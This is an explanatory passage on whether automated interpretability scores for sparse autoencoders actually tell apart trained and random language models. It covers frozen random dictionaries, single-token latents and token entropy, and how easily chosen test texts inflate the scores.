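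These simulations make both causes plausible, but Heap and colleagues leave open which one matters more in a transformer. The toy network has two layers and no attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and nobody wrote or scored descriptions of its latents.

Added sparsity also can't produce a high interpretability score by itself. If a random network turns noise into something an SAE can rebuild sparsely, the resulting latents still respond to noise, and no description will predict when they activate. A latent is describable only if its activity depends on the text in some regular way. In a random model, that regularity can come only from the input and the network's fixed structure, so preservation must be at least part of the explanation.

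### Experiments that did separate trained from random

Earlier comparisons of random and trained models had found clear differences. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights and found it much less interpretable than one from the trained model. The team could make little sense of the SAE's latents, except those that fire on a single token. The team concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Its automated scores showed the difference in interpretability less clearly.

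In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on transformers trained on board games with SAEs on random transformers. Researchers know in advance many properties of a board position that a trained model should represent, such as a knight on f3 in chess, so they can check whether any latent matches one. The SAEs on trained models did better on these checks.

Neither experiment contradicts Heap and colleagues. The board-game checks start from a list of features worth finding, and a person reading latents by hand will notice when they are all trivial. An average of automated scores doesn't measure whether the latents include those features or are nontrivial. Together, the experiments suggest that SAEs on trained and random models do differ, but that the average doesn't reflect the difference. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the models also differ greatly in size and kind.

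### Is the score wrong?

The result may mean that the score doesn't detect whether the model has learned anything. A more charitable reading is that every step worked correctly and the "record" latent's score of 0.97 is accurate. A random model does carry information about its current input token. The SAE recovers that information, the explainer describes it correctly, and the scorer confirms the description.

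The evidence supports both readings because they concern different claims. The control shows that the score depends on whether a latent's activity follows the text, and the random models show that it depends little, if at all, on whether training created the connection. A score of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a latent follows a pattern somebody can describe, but poor evidence that the language model learned that pattern. On the charitable reading, neither the SAE nor the scorer is in error, but high scores still don't support the usual conclusion that an SAE has revealed something about how a trained model works.

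Under the charitable reading, latents from trained and random models could still differ greatly in content. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tend to fire on fewer different tokens, which suggests that the trained models' latents are more complex, but this added complexity doesn't raise their score.

According to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and Sam Marks, another author of SAEBench, took a similar view, accepting the results but attributing them partly to the scoring pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

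Heap and colleagues narrowed their claims between versions of their paper. It was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in January 2025 and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* when it appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The old title could suggest that SAEs find patterns in anything, while the new one identifies the measurements as the problem. In the original abstract, they stated without qualification that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents. In the revised abstract, they limit the similarity to "many settings" and call the common measurements "useful but insufficient proxies". They recommend that researchers routinely compare their SAEs with ones fitted to random models, and look for direct measures of how abstract a latent is.

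### A partly random dictionary on a trained language model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where they trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three versions whose random parts were either frozen or could change only within limits during training.

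In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and fixed, so training can change only when the latent fires and how strongly. In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations, and training can change only its firing threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training can turn it by up to about 37 degrees.

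Korznikov and colleagues scored each dictionary on a sample of 200 latents, at an L0 of 160. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples. It then judged whether each of 100 new texts activated the latent, as half of them did. The score is the share of texts it judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

The fully trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.90 and the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, a gap small enough to come from the choice of 200 latents. The dictionary with a frozen random encoder did far worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average could be at most 0.79, which would require all of those to score 1 and the rest to score 0.7. That is at least 0.11 below the fully trained dictionary, several times the gap for the soft-frozen decoder.

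Korznikov and colleagues report three other measurements. Explained variance measures how accurate the copy is, from 0 for a copy no better than the average activation to 1 for a perfect one. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The table gives the BatchTopK results, averaged over three training seeds.

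| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on all three measures. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at causal editing, and the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is weaker at probing.

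The differences are also fairly consistent. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measurement, using two architectures, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. They computed the interpretability score only once per dictionary, so there is no significance test for it.

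### How random is a half-trained dictionary?

The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. When Korznikov and colleagues froze or restricted the decoder, training could still adjust the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder's high score is therefore less surprising than it first seems, since the encoder had 500 million tokens from which to learn when each latent should be active.

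The score fell sharply only for the frozen encoder, which is the version that randomises what the score measures. More surprisingly, 30% of its latents did well. At an L0 of 160, an average latent in this dictionary fires on about 0.2% of tokens, those whose activations lie furthest along its random direction. The texts containing these tokens are presumably often similar, because a trained model gives similar activations to similar texts. If so, the random direction picks out, by chance, a pattern that comes from the language model.

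The result for the decoder still matters in practice because researchers use a latent's direction as well as its description, for instance by adding the direction to the activations to steer what the model writes. The interpretability score doesn't test the direction, so a description could be accurate about when a latent fires but have little to do with the latent's direction.

"Nearly random" is also a generous description of the soft-frozen decoder. A direction at the limit of its freedom is

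d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose. If u lines up with a real feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the learned part can be very substantial.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a dictionary is extremely unlikely to contain the directions of real features. They calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within reach of even one of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one with a similarity of 0.6 to it. They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.31, explained variance falls to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68, and sparse probing drops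 only slightly, to 0.64. The test didn't include interpretability scores at the stricter limits, which would have been informative.

The random directions in the table's frozen decoder aren't entirely arbitrary either, because they come from a distribution that matches how Gemma's real activations vary. When the directions are drawn evenly from all possible ones, explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43. The paper's only dictionaries with random weights in both the encoder and the decoder are for CLIP, a model that processes images. Korznikov and colleagues compared these by eye with trained SAEs. In two of the four layers, some trained latents responded to clearer concepts, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

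They chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, explained variance was already 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, but most of the latents' directions had barely moved. They suspect that SAEs get most of their accuracy from small adjustments to random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related pattern in training runs with limited computing power, where reconstruction quality can level off while dictionaries from different random seeds are hardly more alike than random ones. But early training can't show where the directions end up, and the fully trained SAEs explained more variance than the soft-frozen ones in every comparison.

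Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new architecture should also train all three frozen versions and report the gap on each measurement separately.

### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each sample. They then gave four architectures the correct number of latents and L0, and counted how many of the directions each one recovered.

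When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

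This experiment uses no text, so it yields no interpretability scores, but it does bear on the idea that TopK and BatchTopK tie because they contain much the same latents. The two had nearly the same accuracy and the same target L0, yet TopK had found about five times as many of the true features. Similar results on the standard measurements are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries contain similar latents.

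Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK has this advantage on real language models, because its frozen versions also came close to full training on Gemma-2-2B. But they judged that closeness using the same measurements that, by their own account, can't show whether a dictionary has found real features. They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, like those in real text. TopK did best there too. At k = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. TopK's advantage may still be limited to artificial data, but the results from frozen dictionaries can't show whether it is.

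## How much of the score comes from latents that fire on a single token?

Many of the describable latents in a language model with random weights respond to a single token. Trained models have such latents too, and they are the easiest kind to describe and test, so a dictionary with more of them can get a higher average score.

Heap and colleagues show a latent from the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B. In its strongest examples, it fires on the word "Security", in phrases such as "Cyber Security career" and "Security Practitioner". The same word is marked each time, so the latent is easy to explain, and the scorer only has to check for that word. In detection, a random window of text rarely contains "Security", and in fuzzing, the incorrect marks nearly always fall on other words. A random model can also have such a latent, because it gives each token a fixed embedding, as a trained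 model does.

### Token entropy

To measure how far a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues use token entropy. They add up the latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples and divide by the total, which gives each token a share p of the activation. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If all the activation falls on one token, p is 1 and H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8, and H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. An uneven spread lowers H, so a 90%/10% split between two tokens gives 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an equal split.

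In trained models, entropy rises from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later latents respond more to ideas than to words. In randomised models, it tends to be lower and doesn't rise like this. In the control, where a token has no fixed vector for a latent to pick out, entropy is high at every layer.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* lists the entropy and fuzzing score of sixteen latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Each row of the table averages eight of these latents. None of the listed entropies exceeds 0.74, even for latents that fire on many different words, so they are apparently not in bits and can only be compared with one another.

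| Version | Layers | Average entropy | Average fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0–12 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Trained | 16–28 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0–12 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 16–28 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0–12 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Control | 16–28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents have about seven times the entropy of the randomised model's, and they score 0.11 lower, so ranking the two by score would favour the randomised model. The samples are small and the gap is about twice its standard error, so it could still be chance.

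Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against fuzzing score for the larger sample behind their published averages. In the randomised models, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have lower-scoring descriptions. This negative correlation was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. One in layer 20 (entropy 0.64, score 0.90) fires on parts of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. Another, in layer 16 (entropy 0.41, score 0.96), fires on numbers in postal addresses. Among the sixteen latents listed for each version, the correlation is −0.61 for the trained model and −0.88 and −0.54 for the two randomised ones, but sixteen latents are too few to confirm the difference.

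Separating out the latents with an entropy below 0.1 gives a rough estimate of how much single-token latents add to the average score. These latents score 0.94 on average, both in the trained model and in the randomised model that kept its embeddings. The rest average 0.82 in the trained model and 0.81 in the randomised one. The low-entropy latents therefore raise the overall average by about 0.04 in the trained model and 0.06 in the randomised one. The cut-off is arbitrary and the sample is tiny, but this increase is as large as many of the differences between dictionaries in the comparisons above. The remaining latents in the trained model have two and a half times the entropy of those in the randomised model, but score practically the same.

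Firing on one token doesn't guarantee a high score, because the explainer can still miss the pattern. In layer 16 of the randomised model, a latent fires on "blind" in all five listed examples, but its description begins "Various nouns of different types" and scores only 0.67. A poor description can also score well. One latent in the trained model fires on names such as Kreber and Kregen, but the explainer described it as words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition, return or renewal. This description scored 0.96, presumably because the spelling was close enough for the scorer to recognise the marked letters.

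### When the worse dictionary wins

Suppose the single-token latents in two dictionaries, A and B, score 0.95 on average (the numbers here are invented). They make up half of A's latents and 80% of B's. The other latents score 0.75 in A and 0.65 in B.

mean of A = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85

mean of B = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89

B scores 0.04 higher than A, although fewer of its latents fire on more than a single token and the descriptions of those latents are worse. If the two dictionaries had the same proportion of single-token latents, A would score higher, by 0.85 to 0.80 at 50% and by 0.91 to 0.89 at 80%.

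A higher average can therefore mean clearer latents or merely simpler ones. To tell which, researchers would have to report the share of single-token latents and average the other latents separately. Even when the shares are equal, the easy latents dilute any difference between the rest. If both dictionaries have a share s of single-token latents, and these score the same in both, the gap between the averages is

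gap in averages = (1 − s) × gap between the other latents

With s at 0.4, a real gap of 0.05 between the other latents shrinks to 0.03.

### How common are single-token latents?

Estimates differ widely, even for the same dictionaries. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45% of the latents in a widely used public set of ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In one test, they gave the language model single tokens with no other text, and 76% of the latents in layer 8 fired on at least one token. They also examined the first 21 latents in that layer and classed nine as responding to a single token, such as "told" or "example".

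Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found far fewer in SAEs from the same set. They looked at each latent's twenty highest activations and applied three tests. At least 60% of the twenty had to fall on the same token or variants of it, the token had to be a complete word, and the highest activation v₁ had to stand well clear of the second highest, v₂:

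(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3

Only 364 latents passed, and 91% of them were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report the 364 as 1.48% of latents, but they divide a count from all twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 latents, it is 0.12%. With their loosest thresholds, 7,171 latents pass, or 2.4% of the total.

The strict tests leave only about 30 latents in the other eleven layers combined, but Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 they read in layer 8. The definition probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. When Cho and colleagues dropped the complete-word test, their count rose from 364 to 4,227, so most of the latents that passed the other two tests respond to fragments of words. The gap test may exclude many more. If the twenty activations are separate token occurrences, a latent that responds equally strongly to every "Security"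 will fail. The two highest activations listed for the "Security" latent are 4.375 and 4.3125, a gap of only 0.01.

The strict count is still useful for comparing architectures. Cho and colleagues applied it to eight architectures on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer SAEBench uses, and found shares between 0.92% and 0.99%. If the shares are as close under a looser definition, differences between them can't explain why these architectures tie, although single-token latents could still dilute a real gap and make it harder to see.

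Differences in width are more of a concern. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each latent responds to a smaller set of tokens as dictionaries grow, and Cho and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contain a larger share of single-token latents. SAEBench's scores also rise with width, and some of that rise may come from latents becoming more token-specific.

### Why dictionaries learn so many

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute single-token latents to the uneven frequency of words. In their sample of web text, many short sequences of tokens were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Training minimises the average error, so an SAE reduces it most by reconstructing the activations of common tokens well. In the three layers they plotted, the error was lower for more common tokens. Also, even late in a model, the activations at a position often remain close to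 those the same token produces without context.

The sparsity penalty may add to the effect, according to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They study latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and ask whether these respond to reasoning or only to words that accompany it, such as "wait". In their simplified model, an activation vector has two parts:

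h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every piece of reasoning with strength a. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces, spread at random over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its size. All the directions are orthogonal, and the dictionary contains all of them. Under the standard penalty λ‖h‖₁, where h is the latents' activity, the best sparse code reduces each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

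Suppose a and b are both 1, g covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue loses 0.2 and keeps a strength of 0.8. The components of g are typically only about 0.1 each, so nearly all of them vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what survives is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In this example u is 2 and the limit is 0.054, so at least 95% of the varying part is lost on average. A dictionary with perfect directions would still represent the cue much better than the behaviour that goes with it. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, because real SAE training is more complicated.

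For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the experiments tested the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, by inserting a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text and checking whether the latent fired. Between 45 and 90% of the latents fired, depending on the combination. These latents were selected for an unusually strong link to one kind of text, so the figures can't be applied to a whole dictionary. But the method is a useful control for token identity, because it moves the tokens into a context where the proposed concept is absent.

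### Taking the token out of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm changed the dictionary itself. Their tokenized SAE, which they first presented in 2024, adds a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Dh + c + T(t)

T(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. Before training, it starts as the activation that the token produces with no other context. The encoder works as before, but the latents now have to account only for what the context adds.

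In Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAEs for GPT-2 Small, fewer than 5% of latents fired on any single token presented alone. The SAEs also needed about 25% fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each dictionary on a 1-to-5 scale for consistency (how reliably the latent follows a pattern) and complexity (from single tokens up to deep meaning). Adding the token lookup table to a TopK SAE raised complexity from 1.7 to 3.0 and consistency from 3.4 to 4.2. In a ReLU SAE, complexity rose from 1.1 to 2.9, but consistency fell from 3.6 to 3.4. They treat these ratings as preliminary because they rated so few latents.

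Automated interpretability scores come closer to measuring consistency than complexity, which they don't measure at all, so the ReLU comparison would probably look like a tie or a slight loss. A tokenized SAE could even score lower than an ordinary one, because it lacks the latents that are easiest to describe.

### What token entropy misses

Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control's latents represent no concept, but they have high entropy because they fire on unrelated words. Variant spellings can also raise entropy. "Security", "security" and "SECURITY" may be different tokens, so a latent that fires on eight spellings of one word could have an entropy of 3 bits.

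Low entropy can also hide a dependence on context, because entropy is calculated only from the tokens a latent fires on, not the words before them. In layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent has an entropy of 0.097 because it fires almost entirely on what appears to be a line break. All five of its listed examples come from fiction, so it may respond to paragraph breaks in stories. Another latent in that layer fires mainly on "Development", but in its three listed examples the word always follows "Economic".

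Dooms and Wilhelm measure how much context a latent needs. They take the text that activates it most strongly and find the shortest ending that, on its own, still produces 90% of the peak activation. If one token is enough, the latent doesn't need context. By this measure, tokenized SAEs had more latents that needed at least three tokens. Needing a long ending doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, since one that has memorised a four-word phrase may need all four words.

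### Do single-token latents deserve their scores?

A defender of the score could say that they do, because a language model really does have to represent the word it is reading.

The best evidence for this view comes from Cho and colleagues, who removed single-token latents' contributions from the activations of several trained models and measured the change in the model's logit for the token, its raw score for that token as the next word. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other latents of similar strength. They had chosen single-token latents whose directions resembled the token's embedding, which might have produced the result automatically. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests when they compared these latents with others that resembled embeddings equally closely.

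This is a good defence of an individual latent's score. It doesn't show that a dictionary with a high average score has uncovered much about the model, because the model's vocabulary was known from the start. The same evidence shows that latents for the same word can play different roles. Cho and colleagues paired latents from a BatchTopK dictionary with latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the same model, matching them by token. Across the 627 pairs, removing the BatchTopK latents tended to disrupt later layers more. A description that named the word would fit both latents in a pair and could earn both the same score.

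## Do the chosen text examples make the test too easy?

A latent's score depends partly on the texts used to test its description. Researchers pick active texts, which a good description should match, and inactive texts, which it should rule out. If the active texts are all alike and the inactive ones have nothing in common with them, even a poor description will pass, and two quite different dictionaries can get the same score.

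### What the strongest examples hide

Researchers often describe a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, but most of its activity is weaker. Suppose a latent's active texts are sorted by strength into ten equal groups, and the two strongest groups are all reports of cricket matches, while the other eight cover a mix of other topics. Anyone who reads only the two strongest groups will describe the latent as "cricket matches". If the test also takes its active texts only from those groups, this description matches all of them. If the test draws equally on all ten groups, the description matches only a fifth of the active texts, so its balanced accuracy is at most (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, even if it correctly excludes every inactive text.

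*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small Pythia model. One entry of the activation vector often reaches its highest values on apostrophes, but apostrophes explain very little of its medium and weak activity. The paper also describes an SAE latent for apostrophes, whose weaker activations fall on similar tokens, such as other punctuation. The two could look much the same to someone who saw only the strongest examples of each.

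Strong examples can also mislead when they all come from one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated an older language model's neurons in each of four collections. For neuron 221, the strongest sentences from a question-and-answer website asked what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings were unrelated.

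Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in activation space, and 14% of randomly chosen sets. The researchers attribute the result for random directions partly to the model giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to one another, so they often share a topic even if the direction means nothing.

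This "interpretability illusion" concerns differences between collections of text, not between strengths of activation. A pipeline that takes its descriptions and tests from one collection, as SAEBench does, can't detect it. If such a pipeline were run separately on three collections, neuron 221 could get a high score each time with a different description.

Random directions do seem to score poorly when the test includes weaker activations, though. Paulo and colleagues scored an untrained SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 random directions, drawing the activating texts from every level of activation strength. Its median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than the 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. The two studies used different models and judges, but their results are consistent if a random direction's strongest examples are coherent and its weaker ones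 show little pattern. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random encoder did better, but training had adjusted when its latents fired.

### Does the choice of active texts change the results?

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation, and tested each description on five of the text fragments that activated the latent most strongly and five random ones. They worried that this made the test too easy, because activations are usually large in the first group and small in the second. When they used only random fragments, scores fell significantly, but SAE latents still scored consistently higher than neurons, random directions and two older methods of decomposing activations, especially in the early layers. The easier test had therefore inflated the scores, but it wasn't the reason SAE latents ranked first. However, they were being compared with much cruder units, and a small gap between two SAE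 architectures might not hold up as well when only random fragments are used.

Random fragments can also bias the comparison. Ten fragments of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, which will rarely include a strong activation unless the latent fires very often. Cunningham and colleagues expect random fragments to underestimate SAEs in particular, because SAE latents fire less often than the other methods' units.

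Drawing equal numbers of active texts from each level of activation strength avoids both problems. Paulo and colleagues tested all their descriptions this way, with ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range. They varied only the examples the explainer saw. The table gives median scores.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
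| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small partly because two effects work against each other. Descriptions based on the examples that activated most strongly were better at ruling out inactive texts but worse at recognising active ones, especially those that activated only weakly. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the most strongly activating texts would miss the second effect.

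For individual latents, the choice of examples can matter far more, and either the strongest or random examples can produce the better score. One latent seemed, from its strongest examples, to be about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Random examples showed that it also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the broader description raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another latent's strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and a description based on them scored 0.89. Given random examples of the same latent, the explainer wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

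Other papers have used easier examples. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes active texts only from the upper half of the activation range. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had a language model predict activations on the same texts it had used to write the description, so the test would not detect a description that fits only those texts.

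SAEBench uses new texts but favours those with strong activations. Its four active windows are the two strongest plus two drawn at random, weighted by activation strength. If strengths were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, three quarters of the weighted draws would come from the upper half of that range, as would 3.5 of the four active windows on average.

There is a reasonable case for favouring strong activations, since they contribute more to the SAE's output and weak ones may be little more than noise. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to a latent's main pattern, especially in coarser dictionaries. But if the amount of this unrelated activity varies between dictionaries, a comparison should include it. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, for instance, testing only on strongly activating texts would have understated the transcoders' lead over SAEs.

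Even when every activation level has equal weight, a high score doesn't guarantee that a latent has one meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no descriptions and instead asks a language model to find the one text among five that doesn't activate the latent. The four active texts in each question come from the same tenth of the activation range, and the score is the average over all the tenths. A latent that fired strongly on cricket matches and weakly on insects could do well on this test, because no question would include active texts about both.

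### Why random inactive texts are easy

A latent might fire on the word "bank" when it means a financial firm. It could be described as "the word 'bank'" or as "banks as financial firms". In SAEBench's test, the four active windows all mention financial banks, and the ten random ones can be about anything. A scorer that applied either description perfectly would get all fourteen right.

The descriptions differ on river banks, but a random window will almost never mention one. If "bank" makes up one token in 10,000 and a fifth of its uses have another meaning, only about one test in 240 will include such a use among its ten random windows. The table shows what happens if researchers choose the inactive windows deliberately.

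| Ten inactive windows | "The word 'bank'" | "Banks as financial firms" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| About river banks | 4 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| About lenders, without the word "bank" | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Both descriptions are incomplete, and each fails on a different kind of text. Only the description "the word 'bank', meaning a financial firm" would pass all three tests.

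Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive texts are very diverse and rarely contain the token a latent responds to. Testing on these texts therefore can't show whether the latent fires on that token everywhere or only in a particular context.

A small test with random texts also makes descriptions look more useful than they are. Suppose a latent is active in one window in 1,000, and its description matches every active window and 1% of the inactive ones. A test with ten random inactive windows will find no mistakes about 90% of the time. In ordinary text, however, the description will match about ten inactive windows for every active one, so only about 9% of its matches will be right.

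Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because latents become sparser and more specific. A wide dictionary might have one latent for "stop" in general and another for "stop" after "don't", and the description "stop" could score well for both. SAEBench scores rise with dictionary width, but wider dictionaries could have more latents with descriptions that are too broad, and random windows would rarely show it.

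### Tests with harder inactive texts

EleutherAI tried a harder version of detection. For each latent, it found the ten other latents with the most similar decoder directions and used their strongest examples as the inactive texts. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to roughly chance. It rose again when the inactive texts came from less similar latents.

Part of the fall may be an error in the labels. Similar latents often fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI didn't remove these, so some of the "inactive" texts were really active. Let c be the share of mislabelled texts, and assume that the scorer accepts them as often as it accepts other active texts. Then

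measured balanced accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − c) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5)

If half the texts were mislabelled, a true balanced accuracy of 0.80 would be measured as 0.65. Mislabelling alone would bring it down to about 0.5 only if nearly all the texts were mislabelled. More likely, many descriptions were too broad to separate similar texts.

EleutherAI also tested descriptions without choosing any inactive texts. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description, and EleutherAI checked whether they activated the latent. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the texts didn't activate it. The description may have left out some necessary context, or the model may have been bad at writing examples. A description that is too broad could also pass this test, because the model might write only the most typical examples and none of the cases where the description fails.

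Another method uses inactive texts that resemble the active ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) scores crosscoders, which are dictionaries fitted to two language models at once. It joins a latent's active examples, converts the combined text into a vector that represents its meaning, and picks the inactive windows with the closest vectors. The paper calls this "a strictly harder task" than using random texts.

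The method used to find hard texts could determine which description scores higher. For the "bank" latent, a search by meaning would probably return texts about lenders and mortgages, which count against "banks as financial firms" but not against "the word 'bank'". A search for latents with similar directions might instead find one for river banks, whose texts would count against "the word 'bank'" but not against "banks as financial firms". A paper therefore needs to report how it found its inactive texts as well as that they were hard.

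Fuzzing is also too easy if the wrong marks are in texts on unrelated topics, because the scorer can answer from the topic alone. In the *Kronecker Factorization* paper, a quarter of the fuzzing examples are active texts with the wrong tokens marked, so the scorer has to know which words matter. EleutherAI's early version of fuzzing also had such examples, but its researchers read through the results and found that the scorer failed badly on them. They suspected that the task was too hard.

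EleutherAI's result with similar latents shows how far scores can fall, but not whether the ranking of dictionaries would change. Harder texts wouldn't necessarily favour the better dictionary. Suppose dictionary A has a latent for financial banks, and dictionary B has one that fires on "bank" in any sense. The explainer sees only active examples and might describe both as "the word 'bank'". That description would then fail for A's latent on texts about river banks, where the latent is inactive, but pass for B's, which fires on them. A would lose points because its latent makes a finer distinction than its description does. A fairer procedure would also show the explainer some similar inactive texts, so that it could describe the distinction.

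### Free points and correction for chance

The test that Karvonen and colleagues use gives 10/14, or 0.71, to a scorer that always answers "none", provided that no random window activates the latent. A common way to remove such free points is to rescale the score so that this floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A mean of 0.84 then becomes (0.84 − 0.714)/(1 − 0.714) = 0.44. If the scorer never picks an inactive window, it finds 44% of the active ones. But it would also score about 0.84 if it found 80% of the active windows and picked 14% of the inactive ones, so the corrected score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

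Rescaling makes the gaps between dictionaries look larger. A second dictionary with a mean of 0.86 has a corrected score of 0.51, so a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.07. But the noise grows by the same factor of 3.5. If the noise in the gap was 0.014, it is now 0.049, and the gap is still about 1.4 times the noise. Correcting for chance shows more accurately how good the descriptions are, but it doesn't make two dictionaries easier to tell apart.

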